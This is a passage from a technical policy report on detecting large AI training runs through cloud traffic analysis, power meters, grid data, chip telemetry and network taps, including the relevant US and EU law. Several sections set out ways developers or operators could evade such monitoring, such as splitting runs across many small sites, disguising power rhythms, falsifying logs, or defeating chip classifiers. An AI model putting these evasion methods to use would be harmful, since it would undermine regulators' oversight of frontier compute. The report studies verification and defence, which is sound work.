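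The provider's reason for looking also matters. A company that searches its customers' data for its own reasons is not bound by the Fourth Amendment, but a company that searches mainly to help the government may count as a government agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned files for images of child abuse. The law required Google to report such images if it found them, but did not require it to search. A rule that ordered providers to classify every workload would come closer to a compelled search. The legal problem would be serious if the provider had to open customers' files, but probably minor if it used only traffic data that the Fourth Amendment does not protect.

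If a classifier flags a job, a regulator may still need a warrant to see the training data, no matter how high the job's score. Two federal appeals courts have held that the government went too far when it opened files without a warrant after a company's software had flagged them but no employee had viewed them. Two others have allowed it.

Reporting duties also raise a First Amendment question, because they force a company to speak. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Lu puts the time of a training run and the amount of compute in this category. An assessment of whether a model could help with cyberattacks is more subjective and would face stricter review. A report that a job is "50% likely to be training" falls between the two, since the measurements are facts but the percentage depends on how the provider models them.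 Lu thinks forcing a provider to build a way around its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

The big providers' contracts make a similar distinction. Amazon promises not to access customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it, Microsoft denies its staff access by default, and Google reserves the right to process data to provide, secure and monitor its services. Lu found no policy that said the provider would actively monitor content for law enforcement. All three also sell confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in the machine's memory during processing, so even the provider cannot read it. The provider can still count the packets, because its switches have to deliver them. This gives traffic analysis an advantage over methods that need to inspect a customer's code or data.

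### Rules in force and rules proposed

A provider that is allowed to classify workloads may have no duty to do so. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would not have created one, since it covered only training runs that providers knew about and did not require them to look for others.

US export controls have moved further, mainly on identifying customers. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described access to cloud computing as unregulated. It discussed a bill, RASA, that would extend export controls to remote access. If the Commerce Department then issued rules under the bill, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence. The export rule of November 2026 exempts commercial recommender systems, which gives providers a reason to find out what some customers are running. This falls well short of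 a general duty to classify every customer's jobs as training or other work.

The EU's AI Act places the duty to notify on the company that develops the model. Erben and colleagues think it is technically feasible to check those notifications against data from cloud providers, since providers already collect much of what is needed. Doing so is harder legally, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance, but a developer with an undeclared run would have little reason to ask.

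## Workloads that do not fit the traffic model

The traffic model assumes that copies of a model exchange gradients at every step during training, but do not need to communicate when answering questions. Several common workloads do not fit this pattern. Some train a model with traffic so light or irregular that a provider would miss them or underestimate their size. Others involve no training but load the network as heavily as a training run, so a provider would flag innocent customers. Developers usually choose these designs for speed or cost, not to hide anything.

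### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a bug, and software scores the attempts. Training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can occupy most of the machines.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a production run in which the AI company Reflection trained a 501-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for about four weeks, using roughly 10,500 Nvidia GB300 accelerators. At the run's full size, 1,920 of them trained the model and 8,576 generated text.

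*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of traffic in such a system. The trainers exchange gradients with each other, as in any training run. They also send updated weights to the generators, so new attempts come from a recent version of the model.

A copy of Beam's weights takes up 1 TB at two bytes per value. If each group of generators fetched a full copy every 10 minutes (an assumed interval), it would receive 1.7 GB/s on average. Exchanging gradients for the same model every 10 seconds would require about 200 GB/s per copy. The generators' traffic would be less than a hundredth of ordinary training traffic, but still about a thousand times the text traffic to and from an inference service.

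Developers can shrink the weight updates much further. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a model's weights stay the same from one step to the next once they are rounded to the 16-bit format the generators use. Reinforcement learning changes weights only slightly at each step, and rounding usually erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. Sending only the weights that changed cut an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB, with no loss of accuracy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates 32 to 54 times smaller, and up to about 100 times smaller with further compression. A hundredfold reduction would bring the Beam example down to 17 MB/s.

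Traffic between trainers can also fall. Miahi and Belilovsky combined reinforcement learning with DiLoCo and sent only the changes large enough to survive rounding. In their largest test, this cut traffic between trainers by more than 100 times compared with ordinary data parallelism. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

The timing of weight updates also varies. Reflection's generators switch to new weights at different moments, and a single long attempt can span several versions of the model. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a software library for these transfers that has four modes, depending on whether the trainers, the generators, both or neither keep working during a transfer. A provider looking for machines with synchronized traffic could easily find the trainers and miss the generators.

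With complete flow records, Reflection's run would probably appear as one group, because generators fetch weights from the trainers and pass them on to other generators. But some runs have no direct link between trainers and generators. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model by the software company Cursor, describes generators in several clusters across the United States and Europe. The trainers uploaded compressed weight changes to cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them. A provider that removed storage servers from its graph before grouping machines would cut the only recorded connection between training and generation.

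Missing the generators can change the legal outcome. At 40% utilisation, Reflection's 1,920 training accelerators would perform 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations in four weeks, below the European threshold of 10²⁵. All 10,496 accelerators would perform 2.3 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. But 40% is probably too high, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which would put the whole run between 2.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵.

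Developers count this kind of supporting work as training compute. *Thomson* (2026) reports a model's training compute using the method in the EU's guidelines, and the total includes compute from 32 accelerators that only scored the model's answers. A provider that classified such machines as inference would leave out compute that the developer counts.

Other systems alternate the same accelerators between generation and training, so the new weights usually stay inside each machine. *TIDE* (2026) describes how accelerators that finish generating early sit idle until the slowest attempts end, and proposes letting them start training sooner. A provider would see bursts of gradient traffic separated by quiet periods of varying length, which would probably be enough to recognise training but not to estimate its size accurately.

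### Fine-tuning and training inside one pod

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose, often by changing only a small share of its weights. The most common method, LoRA, freezes the original model and trains small sets of extra weights. This reduces traffic much more than computation, because data still has to pass through the whole model.

Direct measurements of this traffic are scarce, but the size of a job's checkpoint allows a rough estimate. *ReclaimNet* (2026), a study of shared campus computers, puts the trainable weights and optimiser data at about 720 MB for LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with up to 48 GB for full training of language models. If the 720 MB consists of three four-byte numbers per trainable weight, there are 60 million such weights. At two bytes per value, their gradient would be 120 MB, compared with 14 GB for the whole model. With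 many copies of the model, each copy sends about twice the size of the gradient per step, so a 10-second step would require 24 MB/s per copy for LoRA and 2.8 GB/s for full training.

That still exceeds the 1 MB/s alarm threshold that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed. However, a model of this size fits on one machine, and a job on one machine sends no gradients over the network. A provider would miss such a job, but it would also be small. A machine with eight H100s at 40% utilisation would take a year to perform 10²³ operations, the limit for fine-tuning in the strictest international agreement that Scher and co-authors have proposed.

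Whole training runs can also stay inside one pod, where a meter on the boundary records almost nothing. How much this matters depends on the size of the pod. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the speeds of standard pods. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform the following amounts of training in 90 days:

| Pod | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
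|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Nvidia DGX H100 SuperPOD | 256 | 7.9 × 10²³ |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,096 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Google TPU v5p | 8,960 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

A single TPU v5p pod would pass the European threshold in about 70 days, while the two Nvidia pods would need years. A meter at the pod boundary therefore works only if the regulator keeps pods small, as in Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip version. In a larger pod, a provider would need to measure traffic inside the pod, but Google's TPUs exchange much of their data over dedicated links that bypass ordinary network ports.

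### Training across distant sites

A developer may also spread one run over several data centres because no single site has enough power or chips. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) recommend that Europe prepare for this. At the beginning of 2026, Europe's working AI chips were equivalent to about 123,000 H100s, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States, and were scattered over clusters too small for frontier training. Several smaller sites in different countries can get electricity connections sooner than one huge site because their applications move through separate national queues at the same time. Spreading the sites over several countries also makes political agreement easier.

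A training run split across providers would look like a smaller run to each of them. If three providers each hosted a third of a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, each would see heavy training traffic on its own site but count only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. The traffic between sites might be the only sign that the three parts belong to one run, and low-communication training can make that traffic very light.

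Rahman takes this to an extreme and asks whether a developer could train a frontier-scale model on many tiny sites while a regulator was actively looking for it. Each site has computing power equivalent to at most 16 H100s, which is the registration limit in the agreement that Scher and co-authors proposed, and an ordinary 100 Mbit/s internet connection. The developer has up to two years. Rahman's simulator estimates the useful compute as

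C_local = C × η, with η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

where C is the number of operations the chips perform and η is the share that remains useful. The three factors cover the losses from synchronising rarely, from compressing the updates, and from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. (A fourth applies when a model is too large for one site.) For a run on 34 sites, η is 0.37, and the averaging factor, at around 0.4, accounts for most of the loss.

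| Useful compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Ideal centralised run giving equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column is lower for large runs because each site can hold only a fairly small model, so the developer has to train it for far longer than is efficient. Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold, although at 10²⁵ operations it costs about three times as much as training in one place.

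Such a run would cross a legal threshold sooner than the table suggests, because legal thresholds apply to all the operations the chips perform, not only the useful ones. To get 10²⁵ useful operations, the 34 sites would have to perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ in total, so 13 of them together would already exceed the European limit. The resulting model would be weaker than its total operation count suggests.

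The quality estimates are less certain for large runs. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, using at most 16 copies of the model. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but says there is substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ operations.

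Each site in Rahman's scenario needs less than 40 Mbit/s, while the average US household connection offers 310 Mbit/s for downloads and 57 Mbit/s for uploads. The developer could also add pauses, vary the rate, or route the data through intermediate servers without slowing the training. Rahman therefore rates internet traffic monitoring as having very low effectiveness, even against private developers. An internet carrier would have to pick out these sites from millions of customers. Metering a pod that the regulator already knows about is more likely to work, because the inspector only has to check one link, and 40 Mbit/s is 5 MB/s, five times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm level.

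Rahman recommends a registry of chips that can verify their location, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice, none of which depend on traffic. Rahman also wants the registration limit to cover memory as well as speed, since older chips with a lot of memory can hold large models without exceeding a speed limit. A limit of 1,280 GB per site would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ operations by roughly 50%. The registry is probably the most useful of these measures to a cloud provider, because it would show whether a customer with a modest job also had chips elsewhere.

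### Inference that looks like training

Inference can cause the opposite error if it is mistaken for training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and R&D. With that much inference, even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms.

Large mixture-of-experts models no longer fit on one ordinary machine. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) reports that production services typically spread a model's experts over 16 to 64 accelerators on 2 to 16 machines. *Communicate the Change* (2026) describes one such arrangement with four machines, in which data for each token went to an average of 2.73 of the three other machines. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that spreading the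 experts out can also make text generation more efficient, because each accelerator reads fewer weights from memory at every step.

This traffic can be heavier than training traffic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) calculates the maximum speed of such a service when each accelerator has a 400 Gbit/s port. Communication alone would take 14.76 milliseconds per output token, with the port sending continuously at its 50 GB/s limit. By the earlier estimate, training the same model would need only about 3.7 GB/s per port for gradients. DeepSeek's figure is a theoretical limit, and a real service would average less, but a provider can't assume that a busy port means training.

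Inference traffic is also regular. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (Thürmer, Scotto di Perto et al., 2026) proposes fixed optical connections for inference because the same groups of accelerators make the same exchanges for every token. Adding users makes the messages larger but doesn't change which accelerators communicate. The main difference in timing is that each cycle lasts milliseconds, while a training step lasts seconds. A provider that reads its counters once a second would miss the cycle and so could not use its length to tell inference from training.

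Expert traffic is weak evidence of whether a workload is training or inference, because it can appear in both. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek also spread experts over eight machines when it trained the model. A better test is the number of accelerators that exchange traffic as a group, which can be estimated from flow records. In a large training run, the exchange of gradients links all copies of the model into one group of thousands of accelerators, while in inference each copy can form its own group of a few dozen.

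The size test becomes less reliable when a service reads prompts and writes answers on different machines. If any prompt-reading machine can send its stored intermediate results (the key-value cache) to any answer-writing machine, these transfers connect the whole service into one large group. *ARK* (2026) cites the system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot as a production example.

In *Prefill-as-a-Service*, researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University measured how fast machines produce this data. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, an eight-accelerator machine running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gbit/s, or 7.5 GB/s. That is more than twice the traffic between the two machines in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's training runs. Newer models that store less data per token produced 2.6 to 8.3 Gbit/s. For 512 accelerators, the total would be 3.8 Tbit/s with MiniMax-M2.5 but about 170 Gbit/s with Ring-2.5-1T,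 one of the newer models.

The smaller volume makes it practical to process prompts in one data centre and generate answers in another. This split also makes inference traffic look like traffic from training across distant sites. The link would carry 170 Gbit/s, more than the 104 Gbit/s that the Google team calculated for ordinary training of a 5-billion-parameter model across two data centres.

The direction of traffic helps separate the two. In a ring all-reduce, every machine sends as much as it receives, while cache transfers flow from the machines that read prompts to the machines that write responses. Byte counts per machine would be enough to reveal this imbalance. Cache transfers also start when a machine finishes reading a user's prompt, so their timing follows demand, and their size depends on the length of the prompt.

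One-way traffic does not rule out training, because weight updates in reinforcement learning also flow mainly from trainers to generators. Loading a finished model produces one-way traffic too, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend an exception to their alarm for it. Beam's weights are 1 TB, so starting a new copy brings in far more than the 2 GB per hour that would set off the alarm. But a provider that ignored all loading would also ignore uncompressed weight updates, which look like loading the same model repeatedly. A better exception would allow a limited number of loads per day and require an explanation for any more.

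### Scientific simulations

Some regular traffic has nothing to do with AI. Weather models and many other simulations divide space into blocks and assign one to each processor. After every time step, neighbouring blocks exchange the values along their shared faces. If each machine simulates a cube with 1,000 cells on each side and ten 8-byte values per cell, each face holds 80 MB of data, and a machine with six neighbours sends 480 MB per time step. At one step per second, that machine averages 480 MB/s, and all the machines send data in the same steady rhythm.

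Traffic from a simulation could trigger both a volume alarm and a detector that looks for regular cycles. The pattern of connections may not help much in telling the simulation apart from training, because exchanges between neighbouring machines can resemble a training pipeline. If the simulation divides space into a row of slices and connects the two ends, the machines form a ring, which is another layout used in training.

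AI training and traditional scientific computing are similar enough that researchers can use the same tools to study both. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) studied AI workloads on up to 4,096 accelerators using a file format first designed for scientific programs, which represents any program as a set of interdependent sends, receives and calculations. In one training step of an 8-billion-parameter model, the 202 exchanges per accelerator fell into only 15 types. Bonato and colleagues describe AI training traffic as far more complex than that of traditional scientific computing, so a classifier might learn to tell them apart. They did not test one, and it is still unknown how often scientific programs would cause false alarms.

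### If a rule covers only large pre-training runs

A regulator could accept most of these errors if the rule covered only large pre-training runs. Pre-training usually needs heavy communication among thousands of accelerators, and Rahman calls it the hardest phase to distribute. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning must also start from a pre-trained model, so a register of pre-training runs would cover the origin of every later version.

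Such a rule may miss much of the computation behind current models. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 accelerators for 21.9 days, about 3.2 million accelerator-hours. Its reinforcement learning took up to 7.1 million, or 2.2 times as many. But if utilisation was half as high during reinforcement learning, as the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges suggest, the two phases used roughly equal amounts of computation.

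Other developers divide their compute very differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 accelerator-hours for the final reinforcement learning run and about 25,000 for the longest phase of continued pre-training. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. The newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own further training of Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had already pre-trained and released that model, so a provider that looked only for pre-training would have found nothing to report about Cursor.

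Several generations of much stronger models can also come from one base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and for 18 months its progress came from later training alone. If so, a register of pre-training runs would have had one entry for the whole series. However, SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announced a much larger model the company was training from scratch.

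A narrower rule would not make size estimates reliable either. Beam used 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider that knew the number of accelerators and the duration, and assumed 40% utilisation, would have estimated 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the true figure, whereas the range suggested earlier requires the true figure to be at least half the estimate. The estimate is too high because Reflection's utilisation averaged 18% and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps it kept.

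A rule limited to pre-training would still give the provider its clearest target, particularly when the run is on one site. Under a broader rule, the provider would have to expect the errors below. The verdicts assume honest measurements, one reading per second, and a provider that relies mainly on the volume and rhythm of traffic.

| Workload | Traffic level | Regularity | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
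| Large pre-training run on one site | High at the machines' ports | Repeats every step | Training (correct) |
| Reinforcement learning on separate accelerators | High among trainers; occasional large transfers to generators | Regular among trainers, often irregular elsewhere | Training for the trainers, inference for the generators; size too low |
| Reinforcement learning on shared accelerators | High in training phases, low in between | Phases of varying length | Probably training; size uncertain |
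| Fine-tuning a small share of the weights | Low, or none on a single machine | Regular where visible | Often missed |
| Training inside one pod | High inside, almost none at the boundary | Regular inside | Missed at the boundary |
| Training across distant sites | High inside large sites, low between them | Regular inside; variable between sites | Several smaller runs |
| Inference with experts on many machines | High | Repeats every few milliseconds; volume follows demand | False alarm, unless the provider checks group size |
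| Inference with separate reading and writing | Medium to high, mostly one-way | Irregular | Possible false alarm, especially between sites |
| Loading a finished model | Very high for a short time, one-way | Once per start | False alarm without an exception |
| Scientific simulation | Low to high | Repeats every time step | Possible false alarm; rate unknown |

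## When the measured party controls the measurements

Traffic records can reveal a training run only if they are accurate. Whether anyone can falsify them depends on who is being checked. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader: a cloud tenant, which controls only the software on the machines it rents, and a hardware operator, which also controls the hardware and the host system underneath.

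The sixth premise (honest measurements) mostly holds when a provider checks on its tenants, because the records come from the provider's own switches. Nothing in the traffic data supports the premise when a regulator checks on a provider. The provider could edit the log, leave machines out of it, or submit a log from another week. Even in the July 2026 interconnect experiment, Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the inspected party install the monitoring software and vouch for its reports.

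### What survives a few false readings

Between honest records and complete control lies the case where only a few measurements are false, for instance because someone has broken into a switch. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, work out what an observer can still know. They add an error term to the equation of network tomography:

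y = Ax + e

At most q entries of the error vector e are nonzero, but they can have any value, and the observer doesn't know which they are. Halder and colleagues prove that the observer can determine a linear combination of the unknowns with certainty only if it could still be calculated after losing any 2q of the measurements. The number is 2q because two explanations of the same readings can each treat a different set of q readings as false, so the true measurements they imply can differ in up to 2q places.

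Suppose someone measures s, t, s + t, then s and t again, and gets 3, 5, 8, 3 and 9. If at most one reading is false, a majority vote shows that t is 5, because t = 9 would require both the 5 and the 8 to be false.

Halder and colleagues also apply the theorem to a small network in which, as in Boolean tomography, the observer has only end-to-end measurements. Each measurement is the total delay along a path, and the unknowns are the delays on the individual links. With one corrupted path, the observer can still be certain of the delays on links 3 and 5 and of the sum of the delays on links 4, 6 and 7. No method can guarantee the correct delay for any link except 3 and 5. With more than one corrupted path, nothing about any link is certain.

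Byte counts per machine are even more fragile. The only check on the eight totals in the earlier four-machine example is that the machines together must receive as much as they send. If the totals balance and at most one counter is false, all eight are right. But if the machines appear to have sent 5 GB and received 4 GB, any of the eight counters could be the false one, and the regulator can't be sure of the total traffic. Errors in two counters can also cancel out and go undetected.

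Flow records contain no cross-check if only one switch logs each transfer. In many data centres, however, a transfer between racks crosses three switches, one in each rack and one above them. If all three log it, a single false record loses the vote. The general rule for a quantity measured on its own is that it needs more than 2q separate measurements. (The theorem sets a demanding standard, since a regulator with a million correct records and one false one would still know a great deal about the traffic.)

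Repeated measurement helps against a compromised switch but not against a dishonest operator. The theorem requires that fewer than half of the measurements are false, and an operator that owns all three switches can change all three records. A regulator therefore needs at least one measurement that the operator cannot alter. Most proposals for such a measurement involve something other than traffic, so they also show what an observer gives up by using endpoint traffic alone.

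### A power meter on the supply cable

A regulator can clamp its own sealed meter onto the cable that supplies a data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (October 2026) ask whether such a meter could reveal a large training run at a site that has declared inference as its main workload. They look for the synchronised training cycle that also makes machines' traffic rise and fall together. Accelerators draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients, and in the paper's simulations this cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times per second.

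The rhythm of a real job drifts, because one slow or overheated component slows every step. The detector therefore follows the rhythm as it moves:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz is compared with the median.
3. It picks one frequency per frame so that the resulting path has the highest score.

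The score is

V = (1/N) × [Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency step chosen in frame j, and L is the logarithm of that frequency's relative strength. The second sum is a penalty for jumping between frequencies. A slowly drifting rhythm keeps a high score, while noise does not, because its strongest frequency jumps around.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 Hz. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%.

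Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. In 43 of 46 settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows. The most effective disguise hid 73% of them. But a training run lasts for weeks, so a regulator can add up weak evidence from many windows. For each window, let p be the share of windows without a large training run that score at least as high. The regulator calculates

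e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the values of e together, one window after another. At an innocent site, e averages 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. A window in the top 1% gives e = 5, so five of these in a row would raise the alarm. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 gives 0.71 and lowers the product.

After one day, this test had caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. Most of the others would probably have escaped however long the regulator watched. With this disguise, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same model quality. Another version required 267% more compute, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours. With the 93% overhead, an operator staying below 10²⁵ operations could only match the quality of a model trained without the disguise on about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

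These numbers come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had no real traces to check it against. They measured the overhead of the disguise on a model with only 30 million parameters. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw, which some operators may install to protect the grid, could also weaken the signal.

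Even a perfect version of this detector would only detect a rhythm, which bulk inference jobs and the chips' power management can also produce. In the simulations, one workload drew 90% of the power available to AI work. A large declared training run would set off the detector constantly, so the regulator could not tell from an alarm whether the site also had a second, undeclared run. The reading covers the whole site and does not show which machines are responsible.

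### Finding hidden sites from the electricity grid

Neither endpoint traffic nor a power meter at a known data centre can reveal a site the regulator doesn't know about. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks for such sites in electricity grid data. The smallest site he considers has 16 H100s, the registration limit Rahman used. In use, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, and cooling adds roughly 60%. The site therefore draws about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 average American households.

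A site that trains continuously is easy to spot if it has its own meter, because few businesses use electricity so evenly. Its load factor, average power divided by peak power, is typically close to 1, compared with around 0.5 for a business that closes at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

A site that shares a meter with a much larger business is harder to find, and a regulator would have to inspect premises in person. Suppose that K of N possible hosts conceal a site and that an inspector always recognises one. The number of random inspections needed to find at least one site with 95% probability is roughly

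n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

Parshall estimates that 235,000 US premises use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip site, and that a run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 131 sites. For that run, the formula gives about 5,300 inspections, or fewer than 3,000 a year. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out around 30,000 a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, so it is harder to catch and would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

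The number of sites is uncertain. Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assumed faster links, whereas Rahman's own estimate for 10²⁶ useful operations was 4,706 sites. With that many, about 75 inspections a year would be enough. Spreading a run across more sites makes each one smaller but gives inspectors more chances to find one.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 farms at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its grid with the total recorded by the customers' meters below it, and reduced the theft by more than 80%. This is the same kind of check as comparing bytes sent with bytes received, except that the power company, not the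 suspect, owns most of the meters.

Parshall assumes that the regulator can trust the grid's meters, which is reasonable inside one country but much less so when one state checks on another. He leaves out sites that generate their own power. Searching the grid's data also means analysing the electricity use of businesses that have nothing to do with AI. In the United States, commercial customers have weaker protection against searches than households do, but Parshall does not examine how far a regulator could legally go.

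### Readings from the chips

Chip readings are the most detailed of these sources, because they show what each accelerator is doing. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, taken once per second, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, and traffic between the chip and the rest of the machine. Across nine chip models and 1,404 runs, the classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

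For a regulator, the more important result is how well the classifier detects disguised training. Over five rounds, the researchers devised 20 families of strategies for disguising training as something else, and retrained the classifier after each round. Classifiers trained only on ordinary workloads missed some second-round disguises every time. Training the classifier on other disguises helped a great deal. When the researchers held out one family at a time and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 92.2%. Accuracy was lowest, between 43% and 87%, on strategies designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings.

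These failures occurred on single accelerators. When several accelerators trained together, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of previously unseen disguised workloads. This is encouraging because a run above a legal threshold needs thousands of accelerators, but the experiments never used more than eight at once. A physical limit also helps the regulator, because the backward pass makes training on a piece of text use roughly three times as much energy as the forward pass alone.

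A provider can use the classifier on its tenants today if it controls the host system that reads the counters. A regulator cannot simply use it on a provider, because the operator's software could return invented values. Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards that would have to come first:

- a way of reading the counters that the operator's software cannot change
- a signature on every reading, made with a key stored in the hardware
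- a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring program

Baker and colleagues count security problems like these, including suppliers that one side does not trust, among the main disadvantages of verification built into chips. Insecure chips already in use might need replacing.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

A network tap, a device that copies whatever passes through a cable, can make traffic records trustworthy again. The regulator would help to design and secure it. Unlike a flow record, the copy can include the traffic's content, so the regulator can check whether a declared workload produces that content.

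*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hashes the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Hashes are short fingerprints that anyone with the data can recalculate but that do not reveal the data.

1. The tap calculates a hash of everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the regulator.
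2. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the regulator picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared workload and compares the results.

The operator cannot swap the data afterwards, because the hashes would no longer match. The regulator does not have to check everything either. If a fraction p of the records is false and the regulator checks k of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is

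1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the regulator has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false, however much traffic there is. If only 0.01% are false, the chance drops to 27%.

The operator fears that the device could leak models or customers' data, and the regulator fears that it could overlook something. Cankaya and colleagues avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters, which contain no software, give the operator its own copy of every message to the regulator, so the operator can check that each one contains only correct hashes. The device also resets features of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as the exact timing of packets.

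A tap at the boundary makes it difficult to get a secretly trained model, or its results, out of the building through the monitored cables, but it doesn't prevent the training. Somebody also has to guard the site against other connections. Taps on the cables between machines would record the training traffic itself, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe those taps separately.

Re-running the samples is the hardest part, and their design leaves it to others. The same program can give slightly different results each time it runs on AI chips, so a mismatch does not prove that a record is false. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that all parties trust "a tall order". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running the samples in facilities with no outside network connection.

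The hardware is at an early stage. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name two physical tap prototypes, one by Ulyssean in 2025 and one by Amodo in 2026. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists open questions about how to split the optical signals inside a cluster and manufacture enough devices, and suggests starting with a site that only runs inference. *Fides*, an open-source software version of a tap, cites an Amodo status report on the 17 strands of engineering work needed to combine taps with re-running. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track.

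### Limiting traffic instead of interpreting it

A regulator could also limit traffic to a level too low for training instead of trying to work out what the traffic means. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (August 2026) proposes this for pods of 72 accelerators. A device at the edge of each pod would limit traffic to 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB/s, in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid Computing calculates that a pod serving text at full speed needs only 5 to 6 MB/s, or up to 60 MB/s if users send many images.

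The design also prevents pods from contacting each other directly, and a router sends each incoming request to a random pod. Machines in different pods therefore can't easily pass intermediate results to one another.

The design is meant to prevent the training of models much larger than today's. Lucid Computing's example is a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times its estimate for the current frontier. Training it would require around 480 TB of memory, and a pod has 30.5 TB, so each copy of the model would occupy 16 pods. In the calculation behind the company's main lower bound, the penalty comes from two factors:

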